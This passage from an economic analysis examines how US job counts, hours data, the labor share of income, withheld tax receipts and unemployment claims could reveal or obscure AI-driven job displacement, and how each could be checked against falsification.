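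Six minutes is also a coarse unit for measuring work across a whole economy. The United States has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, and taking six minutes a week from each removes as much work as cutting 390,000 jobs. The bureau's revisions to the workweek can be as large as six minutes, according to BLS's *Technical Notes for the Current Employment Statistics Survey*, so a change of that size in one month is weak evidence.

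If employers had instead used the extra 16 minutes entirely to cut jobs, they would have needed about a million fewer private-sector workers by mid-2026. That is about 57,000 jobs a month over 18 months, less than half the smallest monthly change that the payroll survey can reliably detect. The cumulative loss would become visible over time, but the job count would not show that AI had caused it.

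Meng and Chen asked whether existing data rule out the possibility that all the time saved by AI becomes lost jobs. Several studies have compared employment in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI and found no clear difference. In the survey, each hour of AI use saves roughly 0.36 hours, so if all the saved time became job losses, an occupation that used AI for 10% of its hours would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. When Meng and Chen re-estimated one of the comparisons, the data were compatible with losses of up to 3.9%, so the full loss could not be ruled out. The same was true of another comparison, where the full loss would have been 3.5% and the limit was 4.5%.

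The data are also compatible with no losses. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. Still, they show that a finding of "no clear effect" does not rule out displacement, because AI use was too low and the employment estimates were too imprecise.

Reported time savings are larger in some office jobs. Bick and colleagues found that in business and financial occupations, the reported share of hours saved rose from 1.5% in early 2025 to 3.2% a year later, which is 77 minutes of a 40-hour week.

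### Monthly revisions

The first estimate for a month uses only the employers' responses that arrive in time, and the bureau revises it in each of the next two months as more come in. In December 2026, the bureau lowered September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily.

The bureau could avoid most of these revisions by waiting for late answers, but it would then have published November's job loss in February instead of on 4 December. For early warning, publishing a rough figure first and a better one later is more useful than publishing only the better one, as long as people treat the first as rough.

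### New and closed firms

The survey cannot sample a company that has just opened. The bureau finds new employers through unemployment insurance tax records, which take seven to nine months to reach its list. It then has to select and enroll them, so in practice a firm is at least a year old before the bureau collects its answers. Closures are also hard to detect, because firms that have shut rarely reply to say so.

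The bureau accounts for new and closed firms with its net birth–death model. It first drops closed firms from the comparison, which in effect assumes that their jobs changed at the same rate as jobs at surviving firms. It uses these assumed jobs to stand in for jobs at new firms. In most months, jobs at new firms roughly offset those lost at closed ones. The bureau then forecasts the remaining difference from about five years of tax records. That forecast is the last term in the formula for the job count.

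This works as long as firms open and close much as they did in recent years, but AI could change that. Small translation or copywriting agencies might close in unusual numbers, and the survey would still count most of their jobs. New companies might also start with three employees and AI agents where they once hired ten people, while the model kept adding jobs based on the old pattern. Both errors would make the job count too high, and neither would fully disappear until the bureau had the tax records.

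### The benchmark revision

The yearly benchmark revision corrects the job count for March, mainly using unemployment insurance records. These records cover about 97% of the jobs in the survey's scope, and the bureau estimates the rest from other sources. It announces a preliminary figure in late summer and makes the correction the following February.

| March | Preliminary revision | Final revision | Average correction per month over the year |
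|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −50,000 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −72,000 |
| 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | −7,000 |

The final 2024 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the final 2025 figure from its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The 2025 revision was 0.5% of all jobs. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) gives an average revision of 0.2% over the past ten years. Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, notes that recent revisions have raised concerns about the survey's accuracy. The small 2026 revision is reassuring, although it combines a reduction of 178,000 in the count of private jobs with an increase of 99,000 in the count of government jobs.

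The correction comes too late to serve as an early warning. If the survey missed a job loss in April 2024, the loss did not enter the official monthly figures until February 2026, 22 months later. The quarterly tax-based counts come out sooner, but Berger (2026) points out in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that in late August 2026 they ran only to December 2025.

The correction can also obscure when losses began. The bureau assumes that the error built up evenly, so it adds one-twelfth of the difference to the previous April's count, two-twelfths to May's and so on. If AI displaced 120,000 people in a single February and the survey missed all of them, the revised figures would show 10,000 fewer jobs created in every month of the year, making a sudden loss look like a slow decline.

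### A safeguard that looks like rigging

The benchmark guards against lasting falsification. Employers file the tax records with state agencies, so a president who controlled the bureau would still not control the original data. A falsified count could last a year or two, long enough to extend past an election, but it would be very hard to sustain for nine years, as Argentina did with its inflation figures.

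The same corrections also lead people to distrust honest statisticians. The benchmark revisions have been negative three years running, and the preliminary one for 2026 would make it four. To someone who doesn't know how the survey works, a bureau that keeps announcing jobs and then removing them seems either incompetent or corrupt. Trump made that accusation after the monthly revisions of July 2025. A month later, the bureau announced the downward revision of 911,000 jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says* noted that this revision covered only two months of his second term. It is hard to read a political motive into a revision like this one, which mostly lowered job growth under Biden but also made the economy Trump inherited look weaker.

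The Economic Policy Institute argues in *Today's BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* that publishing data quickly means revising it later. I agree, but revisions that go the same way for several years also suggest a fault in the method, and the bureau has to be able to admit such a fault without its critics treating the admission as proof of fraud. An automation shock would make this harder. Job counts could be too high for many months in a row, for the reasons given above, and the corrections would arrive just as the public was looking for someone to blame.

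### Hours are harder to check

The bureau has no complete record of hours against which to correct its estimates. The tax-based counts record jobs and wages, and only a few states, including Washington and Oregon, also ask employers for hours. When the bureau benchmarks its estimates, it leaves each detailed industry's average hours unchanged and adjusts only the industry's weight.

A false workweek, unlike a false job count, could fade away without a visible correction. Suppose someone added a tenth of an hour to every industry's estimate in one month, and staff calculated the following months honestly. Each new estimate keeps about 90% of the previous one, so half the error would be gone after seven months and nearly three-quarters after a year. Outsiders would see at most a slight downward drift.

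Two partial checks remain. The first is the household survey, which asks people how many hours they actually worked. Eldridge and colleagues report that the answers are accurate on average compared with time-use diaries. If the workweek held steady in one survey and kept falling in the other, the gap would need explaining, although unpaid overtime and second jobs cause some differences anyway. The second is to multiply jobs, hours and hourly earnings to get total payroll, which outsiders can compare with the wages in the tax records. To hide inflated hours, someone would also have to lower the hourly earnings figure to match. The comparison is rough because the payroll survey excludes irregular bonuses and the tax records include them.

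Few politicians would bother to falsify the average workweek, because it gets little attention next to the job count. Neglect is a more likely threat. Eldridge and colleagues found that about 53% of sampled employers reported a job count and 57% of those also reported hours, so the workweek figure rested on about 30% of the sample. Manning and Mance note that response rates have been lower in the 2020s than before. If the bureau had fewer staff to follow up on missing answers, the hours figures could become unreliable while the job count still looked sound.

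## The labor share of income

The labor share is total payroll, including benefits, divided by the value of what businesses produce. When it falls, a larger share of that value goes to other things, such as profits, taxes or replacing worn-out equipment. In 2026 the official American figure reached its lowest level since the series began in 1947, and many people expect AI to push it lower.

### Pay and productivity

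The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* gives the basic formula:

labor share = total compensation ÷ value of output

Compensation is hourly pay times hours, and the value of output is its price times its quantity. Rearranging these gives:

labor share = (hourly pay ÷ output price) ÷ (quantity of output ÷ hours)

The labor share is real hourly pay divided by productivity, or output per hour. It falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay.

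The November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) has the numbers to check this. Between 2017 and the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 51.7%, output prices 32.7% and productivity 21.9%:

(1.517 ÷ 1.327) ÷ 1.219 = 0.938

The labor share therefore fell by about 6%, from roughly 56.5% of output in 2017 to 53.0%. This formula uses the prices of the goods and services that businesses produce. Consumer prices rose faster, so workers' purchasing power per hour grew by 10.8%, not the 14.3% that the formula implies.

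Hours appear in both halves of the formula and cancel out, so the weak hours data described in the previous section hardly affect the labor share, except through the bureau's estimate for the self-employed.

### Why replacing workers should lower it

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a range of tasks that either people or capital, including software, can do. In the simplest version of their model, each task accounts for a fixed part of the value of output, and the labor share equals the share of tasks that people do.

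Suppose that handling an insurance claim takes ten equally valuable tasks and people do six of them. The labor share is 60%. If AI takes over one more task, it drops to 50%. What happens to total pay depends on how much output grows:

| | Value of output | Labor share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Output grows 10% | 110 | 50% | 55 |
| Output grows 20% | 120 | 50% | 60 |
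| Output grows 30% | 130 | 50% | 65 |

In the last row, the insurer spends more on labor than before, although the labor share has fallen by ten points. A lower share is a sign that machines have taken over tasks, but people may not have lost work. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that technology only slightly better than workers threatens them most, because it takes their tasks without raising output much.

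The labor share need not fall if new work for people appears, such as auditing the AI's decisions. If that task replaces one that a machine used to do, people are back to six tasks out of ten. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this is why the labor share stayed fairly stable in the past while machines took over much of farming and manufacturing.

Prices matter too. The full version of their formula is:

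labor share = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × (r ÷ w)^(1 − σ)]

Γ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. A unit of work costs w when a person does it and r when a machine does. σ measures how easily firms can replace one task with more of another. Suppose Γ is 0.6 and human and machine work cost the same at first, so the labor share is 60%. Machine work then becomes half as expensive as human work. If σ is 1.5, firms shift their spending toward machines and the labor share falls to about 51%. If σ is 0.5, firms still need nearly as much human work as before, so they spend less on the cheaper machines and the labor share rises to 68%.

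In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labor share only if σ is above 1. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation lowers an industry's labor share whatever σ is. The first model describes adding more AI to work that AI and people already share, while the second describes machines starting to do tasks that only people could do before. Both changes are probably under way, so the total effect is hard to predict from theory alone.

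In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" of AI agents because they can replace some workers almost perfectly and are quickly getting cheaper. This is a good reason to expect the share to fall, but new tasks for workers could offset the decline, and a decline could have many other causes.

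### The record lows of 2026

The labor share was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. About two-thirds of that fall had happened by 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes each quarter's figure twice within about ten weeks, then revises it again every September, when the Commerce Department updates the national accounts. The last column of the table is calculated from the early November version of the bureau's labor share index, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

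| Quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Second estimate | After the September update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Third | 53.0% | 52.7% | Due in 2027 |

Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, called the first quarter's 54.1% the lowest share on record. A month later, the figure for that quarter was 53.7%. After the September update, the first quarter was no longer the record low, because the third quarter of 2025 was slightly lower, at 53.9%. In November the bureau called 53.0% the lowest level in the series. It had published 52.8% for the second quarter in September, but the update had since raised that figure.

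These revisions are large compared with the effect of job losses. If AI displaced 100,000 people a month for a year while output and everyone else's pay stayed the same, the labor share would fall by a little under half a percentage point. The first quarter's figure changed by 0.4 points between successive estimates.

The formula also helps to explain the latest falls. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, a post on his blog econjared, Jared Bernstein, an economist who served in the Biden administration, uses a version that calculates the labor share's growth as hourly pay growth minus inflation and productivity growth. In the second quarter of 2026, pay rose at an annual rate of 3.0%, output prices at 7.0% and productivity at 2.1%. Most of that quarter's fall therefore came from inflation, while oil was pushing up prices.

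In the third quarter output prices rose only 2.0%, but productivity grew 4.9%, the fastest rate since 2020. Businesses produced more with no increase in hours, as they would if AI were doing more of the work. But this is only one quarter of data, and a month earlier the bureau's estimate of productivity growth had been 3.6%.

### Measurement choices that change the answer

Self-employed people earn a mixture of pay for their work and profit on what they have invested. The bureau assumes that their time is worth the average hourly compensation of employees and counts the rest as capital income. If a plumber works 2,000 hours and earns $120,000 when employees average $45 an hour, the bureau counts $90,000 as labor income and $30,000 as capital income. If she earns $150,000 the next year for the same hours and employees' average pay hasn't changed, the bureau counts the whole increase as capital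 income, even if she earned more because her skills improved.

*Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, estimates that this method assigned less than a fifth of self-employment income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. The economists Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed a third of the fall in the official share to this method, but two of the bureau's own economists found evidence against that conclusion, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*. An article in the bureau's *Monthly Labor Review* cites a range of one-third to one-half and says the rest of the fall is real.

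The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* attributes the measured drop in labor's share to a 2001 change in method. Before then, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted over four-fifths of self-employment income as labor income. But the bureau now applies the same method to every year since 1947, so the change can't have created a drop within the series. According to Mullin (2019) of the Richmond Fed, there is no particular reason to think any one way of dividing self-employment income between labor and capital is accurate.

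Some economists avoid the problem by studying only corporations, but tax rules distort that measure. An owner who works in her own firm can often choose whether to call her income salary or profit, and for many owners profit is taxed less. Many law and consulting firms, which spend heavily on labor, are partnerships, so the corporate figures exclude them. Research by Owen Zidar, Eric Zwick and colleagues, summarized by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, found that these two effects exaggerate a five-point fall in the corporate labor share by 32%. Correcting for them leaves a fall of more than three points.

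The labor share can also miss some stock-based pay, because when an employee's shares rise in value, the tax system may treat part of the gain as capital income. *Human Capitalists*, a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026), found that adding stock-based pay to wages made the fall in manufacturing's labor share since the 1980s 32% smaller. This matches the other study's 32% by coincidence, and adding the two results together would be a mistake because the studies cover different sectors and years. Both suggest that the data can understate what highly paid staff earn from working when they own part of the company.

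Depreciation is the cost of replacing equipment, buildings and software as they wear out or become obsolete. It accounted for nearly 17% of American income in the second quarter of 2026. DiSalvo and York subtract it, along with taxes on production and on corporate profits, because nobody receives that money as income. Employees get 68.3% of what remains, about the same as in the late 1940s but less than the 75% they received in the 1970s.

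This net measure is better for judging who gains from economic growth, but it can be worse for detecting displacement because AI chips need frequent replacement. Suppose the insurer from the first section still produces $50 million of value a year after cutting its pay bill from $30 million to $18 million, but now spends $10 million a year replacing AI equipment. The same job losses lower its gross labor share from 60% to 36%, but its net labor share only to 45%.

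National accountants also treat most purchased software and research as investment rather than a running cost. In the original example, the insurer paid $4 million for an AI service, and its labor share was 39%. If it had bought the software as a long-lasting asset instead, the accountants would not have subtracted the $4 million from its output, and the share would have been 36%. A change in how firms pay for AI could therefore move the labor share without affecting any workers. Hiring Lab cites a bureau analysis in which software investment grew 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than any other kind of investment.

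The official measure of output includes taxes on production and imports, such as sales taxes and tariffs. This money goes to the government, but counting it in output lowers the labor share. If workers received $53 of every $100 of output and new tariffs added $1 to prices, the share would fall from 53% to 52.5% with no change in anyone's pay or profit.

Prakken removes these taxes and finds no fall in the labor share between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. Tariffs rose sharply during that time, so his correction matters. But his series ends just before the steepest part of the recent decline. The official share fell by about 0.7 points between early 2024 and early 2026, then by 1.3 points in the next two quarters.

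| Measure | Earlier level | Recent level |
|---|---|---|
| Official series (nonfarm businesses) | 63.9% in early 2000 | 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Excluding taxes on production and imports | About 69% in 2000 | About 61% in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Employees' share of net private income | About 75% in the 1970s | 68.3% in the second quarter of 2026 |

All three measures have fallen, but they differ widely in whether they show anything unusual since 2022. The official series also leaves out government and nonprofit organizations, about 15% of the economy, so it would miss the displacement of civil servants. A broader figure that includes them shows a similar low. Employees received 49.6% of all domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may be the first year since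 at least 1929 that they receive less than half.

### An old trend or a new one

The Transformation Tracker, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), follows 12 signs that AI is transforming the American economy. One is the capital share, the part of income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. In July 2026 the researchers rated both the capital share and the growing weight of software and research in companies' assets as "strong evidence" of transformation. They rated four other indicators as mild evidence and six, including productivity growth, as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall.

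The rating depends on an unusual test, in which the researchers fit a trend to each indicator, typically for 1997 to 2019, and then simulate what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. If the average over the latest year is higher than 95% of the simulated values, they call the result strong evidence. For example, if a capital share stood at 40% in 2010 and had been rising by 0.2 points a year, it would reach 43.2% by 2026 without any acceleration, but the test would compare it with a range centered on 40%.

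The researchers designed the test this way so that a persistent trend would count. If the economy is gradually needing less labor, an old trend that continues is part of that process. But the rating doesn't show that AI caused the rise or made it faster, and someone who sees only the words "strong evidence" could easily think it does.

*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the years since the pandemic with earlier business cycles and finds no break in the trend. The labor share rose sharply when the pandemic began and then fell during the recovery, much as it had in cycles before 2000. The fall came from within industries, and the economy shifted little, if at all, toward industries that spend less on labor. AI could lower the labor share within industries, but so could the forces behind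 the previous two declines, which followed the same pattern.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate AI, and credits a decade of ordinary automation, spending on equipment and tighter cost control (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). Other explanations include weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the rise in the capital share came from housing and from markups, the gap between what firms charge and what production costs them. Owner-occupied housing can't explain the fall in the official series, which excludes it. Markups could explain it, because a firm that raises its prices without raising pay lowers its labor share even if it employs the same people to do the same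 work.

The labor share began falling too early for generative AI to be the cause, but older forms of automation could be. In a 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that over the previous three decades machines had displaced labor faster than before, while new tasks had appeared more slowly. However, they inferred this from changes in industries' labor shares that price effects could not explain, so some of what they attributed to automation may be due to rising markups.

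Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, argues that shareholders have not been the main winners. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew 68%, while dividends and interest together grew only 52%. But after-tax corporate profits grew 113%, and companies kept most of the increase to reinvest. Those retained profits still belong to the shareholders. Long is right, though, that taxes on production and imports also grew faster than wages, by 87%.

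### Late, unspecific and open to redefinition

The first figure for a quarter comes out about five weeks after the quarter ends, so a worker who loses her job in early July first affects the published labor share in November. The revisions lengthen the delay, since it takes several quarters to tell a trend from noise. The labor share can also rise at first in a recession, because profits usually fall faster than pay. If companies hold back their AI layoffs until a downturn, as Goldman Sachs economists expect, the labor share could rise just when displacement is worst.

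A fall in the labor share doesn't show what caused it. In 2026 alone, oil prices, tariffs and productivity have all pushed it down. But the labor share does measure whether workers as a group are still getting their usual part of what the economy produces, which job counts can't. Pay cuts and weak raises lower it even when nobody loses a job.

To falsify the labor share, somebody would have to change total compensation or total output, both of which come from the Commerce Department's national accounts. Altering a price index or the length of the workweek would have little effect on the ratio. As with payroll, outsiders can check compensation against the wages in tax records. Listed companies publish audited profits, so a large fall in reported national profits would look suspicious if company earnings were rising. This check is rough because the national figures include private firms and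 use different accounting rules, and few American companies disclose how much they spend on staff.

Changing the definition would be much easier. A government embarrassed by a record low could switch to a net measure or exclude tariffs, and reputable economists already recommend both. The change from 52.7% to a figure in the sixties would be defensible, as some of the early changes to Argentina's price index were. Economists could still calculate the old series as long as the Commerce Department kept publishing compensation, depreciation and taxes separately, so losing that detail would be a more serious warning sign than a new headline number.

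## Tax receipts and unemployment insurance records

An American employer owes tax on wages within days of paying them, so a lost job reduces federal tax receipts months before it affects the published labor share. Employers also report their staff and wages to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter, and laid-off workers apply to the same offices for benefits. Governments keep these records to collect taxes and pay benefits, which makes them hard to falsify but also hard to interpret as economic statistics.

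### From a paycheck to the Treasury

An insurer might pay an unmarried claims handler $50,000 a year, or $1,923 every second Friday. From each paycheck, it withholds about $147 in federal income tax and another $147 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, known as payroll taxes. It adds $147 as the employer's share of payroll taxes, so it owes the Treasury about $441. For 400 such handlers, it owes about $176,000, which is due by the next working day because the total is at least $100,000. Employers that owe less get a few days longer, or until the middle of the following month.

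If payday is Friday 4 December 2026, the taxes withheld from workers' pay arrive on Monday in the government's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On Tuesday the U.S. Treasury includes them in a national total for withheld taxes in its *Daily Treasury Statement*, which lists the government's deposits, withdrawals and borrowing. That total doesn't give the number of workers, their employers or their occupations.

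The Treasury can't tell how much of a deposit is income tax and how much is payroll tax. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), the Treasury divides the money using advance estimates and corrects the split later. In 2024 it moved $34 billion from income taxes to payroll taxes. These corrections don't change the combined total, so the total is safer to follow.

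### Turning daily deposits into a wage signal

Analysts separate withheld taxes from the much more erratic payments that people make themselves. In October 2026, nonwithheld taxes were 36% lower than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026). A later filing deadline for Californians affected by wildfires had raised the October 2025 total.

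The next step is to match paydays. Many employers pay on Fridays or at the end of the month, so one Monday's deposits should be compared with those from another Monday at the same point in the pay cycle. Holidays also shift payments. Whole months need an adjustment too, because the number of weekdays varies. December 2025 had one more weekday than December 2024, and January 2026 had one fewer than January 2025.

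Adding up several weeks or months of receipts removes much of this noise. The table shows the change in withheld taxes from a year earlier, in billions of dollars. The figures are differences between successive cumulative totals in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026), with June's from Thomson Reuters.

| | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
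| One month | +28 | −6 | +10 | +27 | −5 | +29 | +12 |
| Latest three months | – | – | +32 | +31 | +32 | +51 | +36 |

The three-month sums show steady growth, with one jump in May, although January or April alone might have suggested that wages were collapsing. The number of weekdays explains the swing from December to January but not the one from April to May, since May 2026 had one fewer weekday than May 2025.

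More elaborate models estimate how much tax the government should have collected by a given date. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used earlier years to do this for each week of fiscal 2023, with a range for normal variation. By the end of April, individual and payroll taxes were $117 billion below the estimate, far outside that range. The shortfall came mostly from nonwithheld taxes, after falling share prices had reduced people's investment gains. An analyst who looked only at total receipts could have mistaken it for lost wages.

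Finally, analysts have to remove the effect of tax changes:

wage growth = (1 + growth in withheld taxes) ÷ (1 + change in average tax rate) − 1

Suppose withheld taxes rise 4% in a year when a tax cut lowers the average rate from 25% to 24.5%, a reduction of 2%. Wages have then grown 6.1% (1.04 ÷ 0.98 − 1). But a tax cut doesn't always reach paychecks. The 2025 tax law led to larger refunds in spring 2026, which aren't included in the figures for withheld taxes.

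### Why the deposits are hard to fake

Several parties hold records of the same wage payments. The worker has a pay stub, the employer has its accounts, and their banks have records of the transfers. Each January the employer sends the worker and the Social Security Administration a form with the previous year's pay and the tax withheld. The worker then claims credit for that tax on a return. If the Treasury had reported far more withheld tax than employers had paid, the amounts on the forms and returns would add up to less than it reported.

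Some banks publish summaries of their account data. *The Institute Employment Report* (Tinsley and Bowley, 2026), from Bank of America, uses paychecks arriving in customers' accounts to estimate that the number of people on payrolls grew 2.0% over the year to July 2026. The official job count had grown only 0.1% over the year to February, according to American Action Forum's *Slow Growing but Resilient Job Market*. The months differ and the bank's customers aren't a random sample, but with a gap that wide, bank data could expose only a very large falsification of the official count.

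The government's cash also has to reconcile with its borrowing:

change in cash = receipts − spending + net borrowing

In October 2026 the Treasury collected $369 billion and ran a deficit of $404 billion. If it had added $10 billion of fake tax receipts, the reported deficit would have been $394 billion, but the government would still have had to cover $404 billion by borrowing or drawing on its cash balance. Outside records could reveal the $10 billion gap, because bondholders know how much they lent and the Federal Reserve publishes the Treasury's account balance every week. To hide the gap, officials would also have had to invent $10 billion of spending.

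Relabeling real money would be easier. If officials recorded $10 billion of nonwithheld tax as withheld, total receipts and cash would still be correct. Only a few people would need to cooperate, and outsiders might not be sure it had happened until they could compare the figures with tax returns a year or more later.

### The Bureau of Economic Analysis's objection

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, bases its first monthly estimates of wages on the payroll survey and revises them, sometimes by a lot, when the near-complete state records arrive. The bureau has not found withheld taxes reliable enough to improve the early estimates as a general extrapolator, a series whose growth is used to carry the last solid figure forward to the present.

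One of the bureau's reasons is that the same amount of pay can produce different amounts of tax. An extra $1,000 in pay brings in about $273 in income and payroll taxes from the claims handler and about $388 from a lawyer earning $400,000. If pay shifted from handlers to lawyers, withheld taxes would rise even though total wages had not. The other reason is that the Treasury records tax when it receives the money, which may be in a different month from the work.

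By contrast, Moore's *A better way to measure jobs* reported in 2010 that economists at Deutsche Bank valued data on withheld taxes because they were timely and free of revisions. The economists conceded that the data can't distinguish hiring from higher wages or longer hours, but thought total income mattered more than the number of jobs. In Moore's own example, tax receipts in May 2010 were 25% higher than a year earlier, but receipts for January to May were only 3.9% higher, which shows that a single month can easily mislead.

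Withheld taxes can't provide the wage estimates the Bureau of Economic Analysis needs, which must be accurate to a fraction of a percent, but checking whether a government is hiding a collapse in employment requires much less precision. The bureau itself mentions forecasters' observation that large gaps between tax and wage trends have sometimes come before revisions to wages.

### The gap in 2020

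The pandemic produced the largest recent conflict between tax and job data. In May 2020 withheld income tax was 33% lower than a year earlier, but employment had fallen only about 13%. Most of the lost jobs were in low-wage industries, which should have made the fall in tax smaller than the fall in jobs. In Haver Analytics' *Federal Tax Receipts Show A Record Plunge in May* (2020), the economist Joseph Carson called this strong evidence that the job data were wrong. By September employers were hiring again, but receipts were still down 19%.

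Carson had some grounds for suspicion, since many households were not answering the survey and interviewers had misclassified millions of people on temporary layoff as employed. In Haver Analytics' *The Employment Data And Tax Receipts Don't Compute* (2020), he also considered whether firms had stopped sending in taxes or the Treasury had put money in the wrong category. He thought the odds of a Treasury classification error were near zero.

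Misclassification most likely explains much of the gap. From late March 2020, Congress let employers postpone their 6.2% share of Social Security tax. Employers could also keep some of the tax they had withheld, as a credit for paid leave or for retaining staff. The Treasury uses advance estimates to divide deposits between income and payroll tax, so missing payroll tax can look like missing income tax.

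Suppose an employer normally sends $14.00 of income tax and $15.30 of payroll taxes for every $100 of wages. It postpones $6.20 of the payroll taxes and sends $23.10. If the Treasury still assigns $15.30 to payroll taxes, it records only $7.80 of income tax, an apparent fall of 44% although nobody has lost a job. The combined total falls by 21%. Not every employer postponed the tax, so the real effect was smaller, but even partial use of the postponement would open a large gap between recorded and actual income tax.

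The job counts were more accurate than Carson expected. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics later checked its March 2021 count against near-complete state records, it corrected the count by less than half a percent. So in 2020, the series that was harder to falsify was more misleading than the job counts.

### The effect of half a million lost jobs

Suppose AI displaces 500,000 workers who each earn $50,000, and none of them finds another job. Using the claims handler's taxes:

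- Income tax: about $3,820 a year per worker
- Payroll taxes, both shares: $7,650
- Total: $11,470 × 500,000 = $5.7 billion a year, or $478 million a month

Withheld taxes averaged about $313 billion a month between October 2025 and May 2026. The workers held 0.3% of all jobs, but the loss would be only 0.15% of these receipts because better-paid people pay much more of the tax. The monthly changes in the table above typically differ from their average by about $15 billion, more than 30 times the loss. AI would have to displace about 5.2 million such workers to lower receipts by even $5 billion a month.

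Stock pay at technology companies could also hide the loss. When employees receive shares that they fully own, their employer withholds tax on the value as ordinary wages. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* estimates that stock pay at ten large technology companies produces about $14 billion a year in California withholding, 13% of the state's total. It accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in 2026.

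California employers withhold 10.23% of stock pay for the state, according to the financial adviser Savant Wealth, so $14 billion in withholding implies about $137 billion of stock pay. The usual federal rate is 22%, and Medicare tax adds 2.9%. At those rates, a $23 billion (about 17%) rise in stock pay would replace all the federal tax lost from 500,000 workers. Higher share prices could produce that rise in a good year without any hiring. These figures are approximate because the state's estimate relies on assumptions about how many of the companies' employees live in California.

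The AI company Anthropic went public in 2026. *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November* (Sisney, 2026) reports that California's analysts estimate this added roughly $1 billion to the state's withholding in November. The same arithmetic gives about $2.4 billion in federal tax, equal to the tax lost over five months if half a million jobs disappear. AI could therefore raise withheld taxes while it displaces workers, if employees of AI developers earn enough.

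Junior job losses would barely show in tax receipts. If employers stopped filling 100,000 entry-level jobs paying $40,000, the Treasury would collect about $73 million less a month, or 0.02% of withheld taxes. No current worker would lose pay, so receipts would only grow slightly more slowly. One engineer who receives $500,000 in shares generates as much federal tax as 14 of those junior workers.

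### Weekly unemployment claims

Applications for unemployment insurance show layoffs much more directly than tax receipts do. A worker applies to a state office, which checks past earnings and the reason for leaving the job. States send their counts to the Labor Department, which publishes the national total each Thursday for the week that ended the previous Saturday. New claims include applications that the state later rejects. Continuing claims count people who keep claiming benefits in later weeks.

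In the week to 28 November 2026, new claims fell to 181,000, the lowest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The American economy now has more than twice as many jobs as it did then, so layoffs were even rarer relative to the number of jobs. But the week included Thanksgiving, which makes seasonal adjustment difficult, and the economist Thomas Simons called the number "good, but difficult to trust." The four-week average was 194,000. It had mostly stayed between 200,000 and 240,000 since 2022, peaking at 250,750 in June 2023, according to Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026).

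Unemployment claims would show AI layoffs more clearly if the layoffs came suddenly. If employers laid off 500,000 people evenly over a year and half of those people applied for benefits, new claims would rise by about 4,800 a week, well within the normal range. If employers laid off the same number in one month, claims would rise by about 58,000 a week. The four-week average would then reach 252,000, just above its 2023 peak, and the Labor Department would publish that figure within days of the month's end.

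Other events can also cause a jump in claims. In September 2025 weekly claims rose to 263,000. Economists soon traced the rise largely to Texas because each state's figures are public, and officials there blamed an increase in fraudulent applications.

Most people without work don't receive unemployment benefits. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported 1.73 million continuing claims in the week to 21 November, while 7.1 million people were unemployed in October. Self-employed people generally can't claim, nor can most people who quit. Others have used up their benefits or have earned too little to qualify, such as graduates who have never had a job.

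Low claims can therefore accompany a poor job market for young people. The claims figure of 181,000 came out on 3 December, and a day later the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had cut jobs in November. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which employers keep their staff but hire few new people. If AI mainly reduces hiring, claims could stay low for years.

### The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages

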